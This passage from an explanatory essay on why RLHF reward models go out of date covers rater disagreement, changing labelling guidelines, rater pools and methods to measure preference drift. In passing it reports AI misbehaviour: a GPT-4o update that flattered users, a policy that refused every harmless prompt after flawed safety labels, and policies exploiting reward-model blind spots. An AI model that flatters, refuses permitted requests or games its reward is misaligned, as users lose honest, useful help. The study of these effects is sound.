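In a separate experiment, Meta sampled pairs of responses from user traffic and had three raters judge each pair independently. It built three training sets from their labels. The first contained only the pairs all three raters agreed on, the second contained every label, including contradictory ones, and the third contained one random label per pair. Meta then tested the reward models on two versions of the held-out pairs. The table gives the results for the type of reward model used in the cross-batch test.

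| Labels used for training | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous labels only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The same reward model thus appears to be about 60% accurate or 71% accurate, depending on which labels Meta uses to test it. The difference gives a rough idea of how often the raters agreed. If the model only guessed on pairs that divided the raters, the unanimous pairs made up a little under half of the total:

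0.45 × 71% + 0.55 × 50% = 59.5%

Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so the raters shared some preferences, but not many.

The experiment can't show why the annotators disagreed. Some may have been careless, or they may have had lasting differences in taste. Lasting differences could cause drift by making the labels depend on who was working that month, while steady carelessness would not.

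Noise in the test labels also hides real changes in a reward model. Training on the new labels improved accuracy by about four points on unanimous pairs but by at most one point on single labels. A developer who tested only on single labels would have seen almost no benefit from the training, and could miss an equally large decline. Noisy labels were good enough for training, however. The model trained on one random label per pair did as well on the unanimous test as the model trained on unanimous labels, so Meta could have bought one label per pair instead of three.

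The small gain on single labels contrasts with the cross-batch tables, where training on a new batch added 12 to 17 points. If a new batch mainly taught the reward model more about what people find engaging, one might expect the two gains to be closer. The contrast is consistent with the reward model also learning things specific to each batch. The evidence is weak, because Meta gives neither the size nor the date of the three-rater sample. The baseline was also well above chance, so it must have already learned something about preferences, and if it had trained on conversations from the same period, it wasn't out of date to begin with.

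### How stable the guidelines were

Meta's researchers attribute the compatibility of their batches to deliberately keeping the annotation guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments as the product changed. This is plausible, since contradictory rules would produce contradictory labels. But they don't compare their batches with any labelled under changing rules, and the reward model might have fitted those too, if it could distinguish them from the others.

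Their other statements suggest the guidelines were less stable. Besides ranking responses, raters answered structured questions about quality, and these questions "evolved" with user feedback, new features and failures that needed fixing. Only two remained throughout, on whether the character had refused a harmless request and whether its reply followed a repetitive template. One new feature was image generation, which Meta launched with version 9. Version 10, which came between the September and October batches, also let characters send images without being asked. A reward model trained on data up to September had probably seen few examples of this, and raters had to decide for the first time whether an unrequested picture made a conversation more engaging.

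The reward model learned from the rankings, and the ranking question may have stayed the same while the other questions changed. Even so, a rater who has just looked for templated phrases is more likely to notice them when choosing between two replies.

The clearest rule change came after version 12, which Meta released on 25 November. This version used too many emojis, so Meta adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15. The reward model had scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of conversations from users, but in only 43.7% of conversations from internal testers. When Meta tried it on real users, they chatted no more often than before, and engagement among those who chatted fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and has since tried to keep a new version's win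 rate under the reward model below 65%.

Version 13 came out on 5 January, so the December batch was collected between the two releases and may or may not have used the new guidelines. If it did, the change had little visible effect on the results in the tables. The November reward model did better on December's comparisons than either earlier model had done on the batch after its own cut-off, and the December model still fitted September's labels. A rule about emojis would in any case affect few comparisons after Meta had removed pairs with very different emoji counts. The size of the emoji problem is also unclear, because the main text describes a spike in emoji use at versions 11 and 12, but the appendix gives a higher share of replies with emojis for version 10 (20.2%) than for version 11 (15.9%) or version 12 (16.7%).

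If the guidelines did stay nearly constant from September to December, changes in them can't explain why reward models lost accuracy on newer batches so quickly. The remaining explanations are new kinds of conversation and response, new raters, and new preferences. Meta doesn't report who labelled each batch, so its data can't be used to tell whether the raters changed or the same raters' tastes did.

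### Recent prompts against older ones

Meta also tested the effect of the prompts separately from the labels. It trained two copies of the same policy with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with its latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions, then randomly assigned users to one or the other. It measured engagement by *breadth*, how regularly people used the characters over the test period, and *depth*, how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. The policy trained on recent prompts did 1.6% better on breadth and 10.6% better on depth.

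Meta gives no margin of error for this test. In its tests of versions 8 to 15, the margins were one to five points for depth and half a point to two and a half points for breadth. The gain in depth is therefore probably real, but the gain in breadth is less certain.

The two policies differed only in the conversations they were trained on, so new labels and changes in raters' opinions did not cause the gap between them. The comparison shows that prompts a few versions old can already be noticeably worse for training. It doesn't show how accurate the reward model was on either set, because a policy can also benefit from training on the kind of conversation it will be given.

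The policy may also pick up habits from old conversations. Meta once removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that using them could not raise the policy's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which Meta attributes to the policy imitating earlier turns in the conversation.

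## Records of changed instructions and changed raters

Meta's tables show how quickly reward models became outdated, but they can't separate the effects of new rules, new raters and new conversations. Documents sometimes can, because developers usually leave a record when they rewrite their guidelines or hire different raters. Much of the public record comes from OpenAI. A few experiments also measure how much such changes affect the labels.

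### Different priorities for training and evaluation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the four to nine responses to each prompt.

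The instructions "evolved over the course of the project", according to an appendix. OpenAI's researchers gave raters feedback, changed the extra questions, rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages, and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. Because the questions changed, raters didn't answer every question for every prompt. All 19 raters who replied to an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, so raters can find instructions clear even when the instructions have changed.

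The most important difference was that OpenAI had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The evaluation guidelines made an exception for a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice.

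An invented prompt shows what this does to a label. A user asks for an advert for a herbal tea and wants it to promise a cure for migraines. Response A is a lively advert that makes the promise. Response B is a plainer advert that offers a relaxing cup and leaves out the cure. One rater gives A 7 points for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness and harmlessness, and gives B 4 and 6. The rater holds these opinions throughout. OpenAI stated its priorities in words, but numerical weights make the effect visible:

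| Rule | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on truthfulness and harmlessness | A's total | B's total | Chance that the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 71% |
| Final evaluation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 13% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two totals. The exception doesn't cover A, because a migraine cure is a medical claim. A conscientious rater must therefore reverse the label, even though neither the responses nor the rater's opinion of them has changed.

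Ouyang and colleagues don't report how well their reward model predicted labels made under the evaluation rules, but their data allow a rough estimate. Their reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with the raters whose labels they had learned from, and 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set contained sensitive content. If the new priorities reversed every label on sensitive prompts and none elsewhere, and the model was equally accurate on both kinds, its accuracy would fall to

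0.931 × 72.4% + 0.069 × 27.6% = 69.3%

The real loss could be larger, since a response to a harmless prompt can also be helpful but untrue. It could be smaller, since the more helpful response to a sensitive prompt is often also the safer one. Three points is nearly half the drop Anthropic saw between its base and online sets, so a change of priorities could matter even if it affected few prompts.

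### Safety labels that go out of date

Developers rewrite their rules most often for safety. Meta, for example, rewrote its safety rules during the Llama 2 project. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a production system in which OpenAI periodically retrains its chatbot to fit an updated specification. They warn that human safety labels can become outdated as developers revise guidelines to account for more capable models or changes in user behavior. Developers must then relabel old data or collect more, which is slow and expensive.

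Mu and colleagues also give examples of instructions that failed from the start. Some raters who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers audited a sample of labels every week, looked for gaps in the instructions and sent out new instructions. For instance, they had asked raters to collect "diverse" responses and then had to explain with examples what they meant.

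Raters sampled four responses to each safety-related prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. Many of the prompts only sounded dangerous and deserved an ordinary answer. The instructions didn't specify how many of these harmless prompts should have a refusal among their responses for raters to mark down, and only a third did. As a result, the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though safety labels made up only 1% of its data. The policy trained on its scores refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. The researchers then replaced one of the poorer responses to each harmless prompt with a stock refusal, and a policy trained on the corrected data answered about 85% of such prompts.

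The problem came from the choice of responses to label, not from any rater wanting a chatbot that refused everything. This was therefore a response shift caused by an instruction, and it shows that rules for collecting data can matter as much as rules for judging them.

The remedy that Mu and colleagues propose, *rule-based rewards*, moves the safety rules out of the labels. Researchers first break a policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers then write rules that rank combinations of statements. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above a response with forbidden content. The policy's reward becomes

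total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

where r is an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a number from the grader and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers have a language model write four responses of known rank to every prompt and then minimise the average of

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

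over pairs of these responses. A pair stops contributing once the better response leads by at least one point. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and the only human labels are the researchers' own verdicts on 518 responses, which they used to tune the grader's prompts. After a change of policy, a developer can rewrite the rules and refit the weights without asking raters to judge anything again.

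In an evaluation by OpenAI researchers who knew the policy well, a chatbot trained with human safety labels avoided unsafe content in every case but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues also trained a reward model on outdated safety data, and the resulting policy refused too often. Adding rule-based rewards reduced needless refusals by 10% and improved safety. This is direct evidence that new rules can correct a model built on old labels, but weak evidence of how much harm the old labels did, because the paper doesn't explain which rules had changed, and chatbots trained on current human labels also refused too often.

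Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to use for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, because researchers can't easily write explicit rules for these tasks. Helpfulness labels would then still come from people and become outdated when the labeling instructions changed.

### Revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, several times since first publishing it in 2024. It intended the first version partly as guidance for researchers and data labellers. OpenAI hasn't published the instructions its raters follow now, so any link between a later revision and a change in labels is an inference.

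The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", as listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI intended the February 2025 version to cover every reason for refusing a request, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That version also asked for a warm, empathetic tone and gave default advice on formatting, such as when to use bullet points. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users and developers could override such defaults.

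Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision of 29 October 2026 instead removed much of the detailed style guidance, adjusted some default behaviours and reorganised the Model Spec around broad values such as honesty and care. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

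Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the document similar overall. When OpenAI retired the style guidance, it removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz objects were never matters of style.

If OpenAI's raters or AI graders work from rules like these, the revision should have changed labels on tone and format more than those on refusals. Raters who used to mark down replies for ignoring the formatting advice would have to rely on their own taste, and would probably agree less. A reward model trained on the older labels would lose accuracy on pairs of equally correct answers that differ mainly in presentation. Those pairs become more common as models improve.

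The date of a revision also doesn't reliably show when labels changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Raters could have received new instructions months before or after the Spec was published.

### The same comparisons under two questions

An experiment in which the same people judge the same responses under different instructions can measure effects that documents only suggest. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to this design with 720 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science to judge the comparisons in two formats, with two students per item. In one format, the students rated each response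 separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and marked how much better it was. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a different order.

Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the separate ratings into choices by checking which response had the higher score. A student's direct choice matched the choice derived from their ratings 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the two favoured opposite responses, and in 28% the student had a preference under one format but not the other. Two students answering the same direct question matched 59% of the time and favoured opposite responses in 19% of cases. Measured by exact matches, changing the question changed the labels about as much as changing the student did.

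Reversing 12% of labels at random would lower the accuracy of a 70% accurate reward model by about five points. The actual drop from such a change is probably smaller, because people reverse themselves mostly on close pairs, where the reward model does little better than chance. Some of the 12% is also random error. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not have students answer the same question twice, which would have shown how much.

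Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters' scores were at least three points apart. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous under one format were also ambiguous under the other. Developers usually attribute greater disagreement in a later round to more closely matched responses, as Meta did for Llama 2, but a different rating format can also change which pairs are hard to judge.

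The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of rewriting detailed guidelines, because both formats asked about "quality" and the training session left students to interpret the word themselves. OpenAI's switch from helpfulness to truthfulness was a much more specific change, and no published experiment of this kind has tested one like it.

### New people under the same rules

To measure the effect of a new rater pool, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The 2.8-point drop is the effect of replacing all the raters while keeping the instructions and the source of the prompts the same.

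That gap is far smaller than the roughly fifteen points that Meta's chat-character reward models lost within a month. But switching to a new vendor would probably produce a larger gap, because all five groups had passed the same screening. OpenAI hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and kept people whose judgements matched its own researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings. The 19 raters who answered its survey were mostly under 35, and about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Another vendor might recruit in other countries and train people differently.

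Developers rarely publish the records needed to study label drift. Anthropic's mix of raters changed, but it gave no label-by-label record. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Data buyers and vendors agree on detailed instructions covering priorities and corner cases, and they usually keep these private.

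The move to expert raters is similarly hard to measure. Lambert reports that much of the demand for human data is now for tasks at the limit of what models can do, and that buyers must book raters in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. An expert can catch subtle errors in a proof that a general contractor would miss, so a reward model trained on contractors' labels should predict experts' labels less accurately than contractors'. But developers tend to introduce experts and harder prompts at the same time. To separate the two effects, a developer would need experts to relabel a sample of the contractors' old comparisons.

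### AI judges and user feedback

A developer can also replace human raters with a language model. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models' labels correlated moderately with people's on which response was better but agreed poorly on how much better it was. Models also tended to agree with one another more than people did.

Labels that agree with one another are easier to predict, so a developer that switched from human to AI labels could see its reward model's accuracy rise even as the labels moved away from what people think. The same could happen without the developer's knowledge if contractors began asking a chatbot which response to choose, and the drift would look like an improvement in the raters.

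Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of grader on the statements in their safety rules and compared the graders' answers with their own. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the medium one was trained with about 0.5% as much computing power.

| Statement to judge | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all statements | 44% | 68% | 75% | 94% |
| The response states that it can't comply | 6% | 94% | 29% | 98% |
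| The response adds content to a brief refusal | 92% | 8% | 10% | 89% |

Larger graders were more accurate on average, but not on every statement. A developer that replaced the small grader with the medium one would have gone from nearly always recognising a refusal to usually getting it wrong, under the same written policy. Mu and colleagues also found that models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. These graders differ much more than two successive versions of a commercial model, so the table exaggerates the effect of a routine upgrade, but it does show that a new grader needs testing on old items, statement by statement.

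The same researchers compared human and automatic labels on a simpler question: whether each prompt called for an answer, a firm refusal or a gentle refusal. The labels agreed on 85% to 96% of prompts, depending on the category. By that measure, automatic labelling changed the desired response for roughly one prompt in eight. If the desired response changed from a refusal to an answer, the ranking of every pair containing one of each would reverse.

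Users also supply labels, and they do so without any instructions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI published no estimate of how much the user ratings contributed to the flattery.

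The link is plausible, because users rate answers to their own questions and many like to be agreed with. Lambert describes flattery as one of the biases that developers seldom think to mention in their instructions. Researchers have also asked whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses. Where the same person does both, as at Anthropic and Meta, giving the judging to someone else would be a rater-pool change even if the developer hired nobody new.

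### Whether a new rule is a new preference

Someone could object that separating instruction change from preference change is artificial, because developers rewrite their rules after learning what people want. Constantin reports that with the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, and that its guidance against telling people what they want to hear came after growing criticism of flattering chatbots. If rules follow public opinion, labels that change with the rules reflect a change in preferences after a delay.

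Some revisions may well reflect a change in people's preferences, but others clearly don't. People outside the United States never wanted the number of an American hotline, and OpenAI's researchers hadn't foreseen that raters would reward it. Correcting the rules in such a case reflects what the developer has learned about existing preferences. Developers also change rules because of law, cost or risk, which have little to do with anyone's preferences.

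InstructGPT is the clearest case of labelling standards differing for reasons other than a change in public opinion. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness in the project's training labels and truthfulness in its evaluations. The two standards served different purposes, and they differed because OpenAI wanted the labels to reward different behaviour.

The objection is stronger for changes that take years, and a developer could test it by having people who have never seen the guidelines judge the same comparisons before and after a revision. If their choices moved toward the new rules, the rules had followed a change in preferences. If only the instructed raters' choices moved, the target had changed without a change in preferences.

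The distinction also affects what a developer can do with its old labels. A new rule has a date and a known scope, so the developer can relabel or discard the comparisons that depended on the old one and keep the rest. A gradual change in taste has no specific date or known scope, so the developer would have to ask people again to find the affected comparisons.

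## Experiments in which people judge the same items again

Changes to the rules or the raters are usually recorded, but researchers can detect a change of mind only by having the same person judge the same comparison again. People also contradict themselves when their views haven't changed, so researchers need to know how often that happens before treating a different answer as evidence of a changed view.

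### How often raters agree with themselves

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with their own earlier labels. In most of those that gave enough detail, raters judged the items again within the same session, when they might have remembered their first answers.

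Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. They chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds.

| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
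| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters' self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had earlier found 74.5% self-agreement on hate-speech labels over a similar interval.

Random error alone can produce the observed rate of agreement, so these figures don't mean that people changed their minds about a quarter of the texts. If a rater has a settled view of whether each text is offensive but mislabels 15% of the texts at random each time, the two sets of labels will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of texts.

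If people also change their minds over time, self-agreement should fall as the interval grows. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two experiments that found this. Li and others (2010) had people repeat a task of matching words in translated sentences after one week, two weeks or a month, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) tested intervals from a few minutes to a few days. Over intervals this short, though, fading memory also lowers self-agreement, because raters who remember their first answer tend to repeat it.

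Longer intervals between judgments are rare. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each with one of seven narrative functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, from five weeks to ten months apart. Self-agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had designed the categories.

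In two of the myths, the expert often assigned the same function one step earlier or later than before. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where a stage of the story started. The evidence comes from one reader and a very open-ended task, but it shows that labels can change a lot while the reader's overall interpretation stays similar.

### Repeated comparisons of chatbot responses

The published test closest to RLHF labelling is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

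Participants preferred the same response again 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, the true overall rate could be from about 57% to 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may be ties rather than reversals.

Tastes are unlikely to change much in three days, so the 68% agreement rate is best read as an estimate of ordinary inconsistency. Raters with fixed preferences who gave the wrong label 20% of the time would agree with themselves at the same rate.

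As with accuracy, self-agreement can fall just because the mix of strong and slight preferences changes. At the rates above, self-agreement would fall from 69% to 63% if the share of strong preferences fell from 70% to 30%. To measure changes in the raters, researchers therefore have to repeat the same comparisons in every round. If they instead repeated a new sample from each round, they couldn't separate changes in the raters from changes in the responses.

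A reward model's accuracy can also exceed people's self-agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the participants' 73.9% self-agreement. But if participants had fixed preferences and made random errors, that self-agreement would imply an error rate of about 15%, and a model that predicted their preferences perfectly would match about 85% of their labels.

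Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied why people contradict themselves. They searched the PRISM dataset for raters who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 of these cases to raters having no real opinion. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

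In another 14 cases, they judged that the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other. They classed four cases as mistakes in carrying out the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

The sorting suggests that large swings in scores seldom reflect a change in a settled view, but it had no category for such a change. It also relied on the researchers' reading of the texts. Because the researchers started with inconsistent scores, the sorting doesn't show how often raters are consistent.

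Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used RLHF datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice. In Meta's three-rater experiment, for instance, three people judged each pair once, so the experiment measured disagreement between people.

### Two questions in one sitting

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset can't show whether raters' preferences changed over time. NVIDIA released the raters' 1-to-5 scores for individual responses first and their preferences between the same responses later, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) explains that raters gave both in a single task, scoring the two responses and then immediately choosing between them.

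Labels depend partly on whether raters score responses or compare them. The strength of preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness scores (0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Yet when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, raters still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time. A developer that switched from scores to comparisons would therefore gain preference labels for many pairs that had previously tied, even if the raters' opinions had not changed.

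Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave consistent answers only 60% of the time when they answered two such questions on separate occasions. Closer agreement is to be expected in HelpSteer2 because its raters had just written down their scores, and Wang and colleagues averaged several raters' labels.

The data may also contain an order effect, since raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured what they had read last. If raters did favour what they had read last, repeating a pair in the same order would make them look more consistent than they are, and always reversing the order would make them look less consistent. Randomising the order each time would at least keep this effect the same from round to round.

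Cleaning the data can also hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely, which raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84 on a version of Cohen's kappa. A developer that did the same in every round could remove much of the evidence that its raters were diverging.

### Stricter verdicts on unchanged models

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and Zheng (2026) followed judgements of fixed model versions for more than a year. They used 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and can pick a winner or say that both are bad.

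Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. That is about ten points in six months, a large rise given that the average share was 17.1%. But the ranking of the models held steady, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The rise persisted when Chen and Zheng controlled for the prompts, and it appeared in every major language and in the periods between changes to the website. This makes response shift and instruction change unlikely explanations. A change in who voted is harder to rule out because anyone could take part. Long-standing users may have become stricter, or newcomers may have had higher expectations.

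This kind of drift would barely affect a standard reward model, which is trained only on which response won. But it could explain some of the growth in "negligibly better / unsure" ratings for Llama 2, since Meta's scale had no "both are bad" option.

The steady ranking is also evidence that voters didn't become more careless, since random votes would have pulled the stronger model's share towards 50%. It is weaker evidence that individual preferences stayed the same, because voters saw new answers each time and reversals in opposite directions would cancel out.

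### Whether exposure changes taste

Anthropic's researchers wondered whether working with better models had raised their raters' expectations. Nobody appears to have tested this on RLHF raters, but two groups of researchers have studied how regular contact with AI changes what people like.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model. The researchers made some versions warm and personal and others cool and formal by adjusting the model's internal activations. Participants talked to the same version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

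After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions' ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation and the cool versions' rose by 0.19. Over the 19 conversations after the first, these trends narrowed the gap by 6.8 points, almost the whole change.

Practice and fatigue are poor explanations, because both groups did the same task equally often. Boredom should have lowered both sets of ratings, but people came to like the cool versions more. The simplest explanation is that their taste in conversational style changed within a month, about the time a few rounds of preference collection take.

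The gap in *helpfulness* ratings between warm and cool versions was close to zero and did not change significantly. By analogy, raters who judge how engaging a reply is, as Meta's did for its chat characters, may be more likely to change their preferences than raters who judge helpfulness. However, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for political ones.

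The experiment differs from RLHF labelling in that participants rated new conversations each day instead of judging the same pair again. They also talked to the model for themselves, without guidelines that can keep a trained rater's labels consistent.

In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. These results show that preferences can change after exposure, but not whether the same people would rank two written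 responses differently.

Judging responses can also change a person's criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that participants grading model outputs added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which it calls "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar effect and raises the question of how much of it is real drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown. A researcher could test this by having participants grade the first outputs again at the end. If the grades had changed, the participants would have changed their standards and not merely met new faults.

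A developer could test Anthropic's conjecture directly by randomly assigning half its raters to label pairs from a weak policy for a month and the other half to label pairs from a strong one. Both groups would then judge the same set of old comparisons.

### Tired raters and stricter ones

Raters who repeat a task for months may also stop paying attention. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Agreement among the three declined over time, and two of them gave runs of identical labels whose length drifted in a way that suggested they were labelling without much attention.

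Changed standards wouldn't normally produce such runs, because they should affect some texts more than others regardless of their order. In preference data, the equivalent warning sign would be a rater who often chose the left-hand response many times in a row.

Planted test items can also help show whether a rater who reverses a choice was careless. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. The researchers included some pairs of identical responses, and in one round 15 of 16 judgements gave these the top score. They also repeated other pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed, and found that each person's ratings were highly stable. People can probably judge similarity more consistently than preference, but the same checks work for RLHF, where a rater who passes them and still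 reverses a choice is unlikely to have been careless.

### What anchor comparisons can detect

Anchor comparisons let a developer estimate how many preferences have reversed. Call a label wrong if it differs from the choice the rater would make most often, and suppose that 20% of labels are wrong. If a preference hasn't changed, two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

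If the preference has reversed, the two labels agree only when one of them is wrong:

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

When a share f of preferences has reversed between rounds, the expected agreement is

(1 − f) × 68% + f × 32% = 68% − f × 36 points

An observed agreement of 64% gives f = 4/36, or about 11%. A change in 11% of preferences lowers agreement by only four points because random errors mask most of the effect.

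A four-point fall is hard to detect. If the developer uses 1,000 anchors to estimate the 68% and another 1,000 to estimate the 64%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) = 2.1 points

The fall is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 95% range for the share of reversed preferences runs from zero to about 23%. The developer would need about 2,200 anchors per estimate for an 80% chance of detecting a reversal of 11% of preferences, and almost 11,000 for the same chance of detecting a reversal of 5%.

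The developer also needs to measure the error rate in both rounds. Suppose no preferences reversed, but tired raters gave the wrong label 27% of the time in the later round. Agreement across rounds would again be 64%. To tell the two cases apart, the developer can have raters label the anchors twice within each round, a few days apart. Agreement within the later round would be about 61% if the error rate had risen, and 68% if some preferences had reversed but the error rate had stayed the same.

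A single formula combines these measurements:

f = ½ × [1 − (2A₁₂ − 1) / √((2A₁₁ − 1) × (2A₂₂ − 1))]

where A₁₁ is agreement between two labels from the first round, A₂₂ is agreement between two from the second, and A₁₂ is agreement between one from each. With 68%, 68% and 64%, it gives 11%. With 68%, 61% and 64%, it gives zero.

Memory can distort the result. If raters remember some of their answers from a few days earlier, agreement within each round might be 72% instead of 68%, which would raise the formula's estimate of the share of reversed preferences from 11% to 18%.

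The formula also treats every pair as equally hard. On a close pair where 35% of labels are wrong, a reversal lowers the chance of agreement by only nine percentage points, compared with 81 on a clear pair where 5% are wrong. Reversals are probably most common on close pairs, so the formula will tend to miss them. It counts only reversals, so a preference that weakens without reversing looks like a higher error rate, unless planted items with an obvious answer show that the rater is still paying attention.

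Labelling 1,000 anchors twice in each of two rounds takes 4,000 labels, equal to about 1.6% of Meta's last weekly batch for Llama 2. Anchors therefore add little labelling work for a large developer, provided that the same raters are still available. Dropout can be a serious problem, because nearly half of the crowdworkers in *Consistency is Key* dropped out, and those who stay may be more consistent than those who leave.

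### Crossing raters, instructions and comparisons

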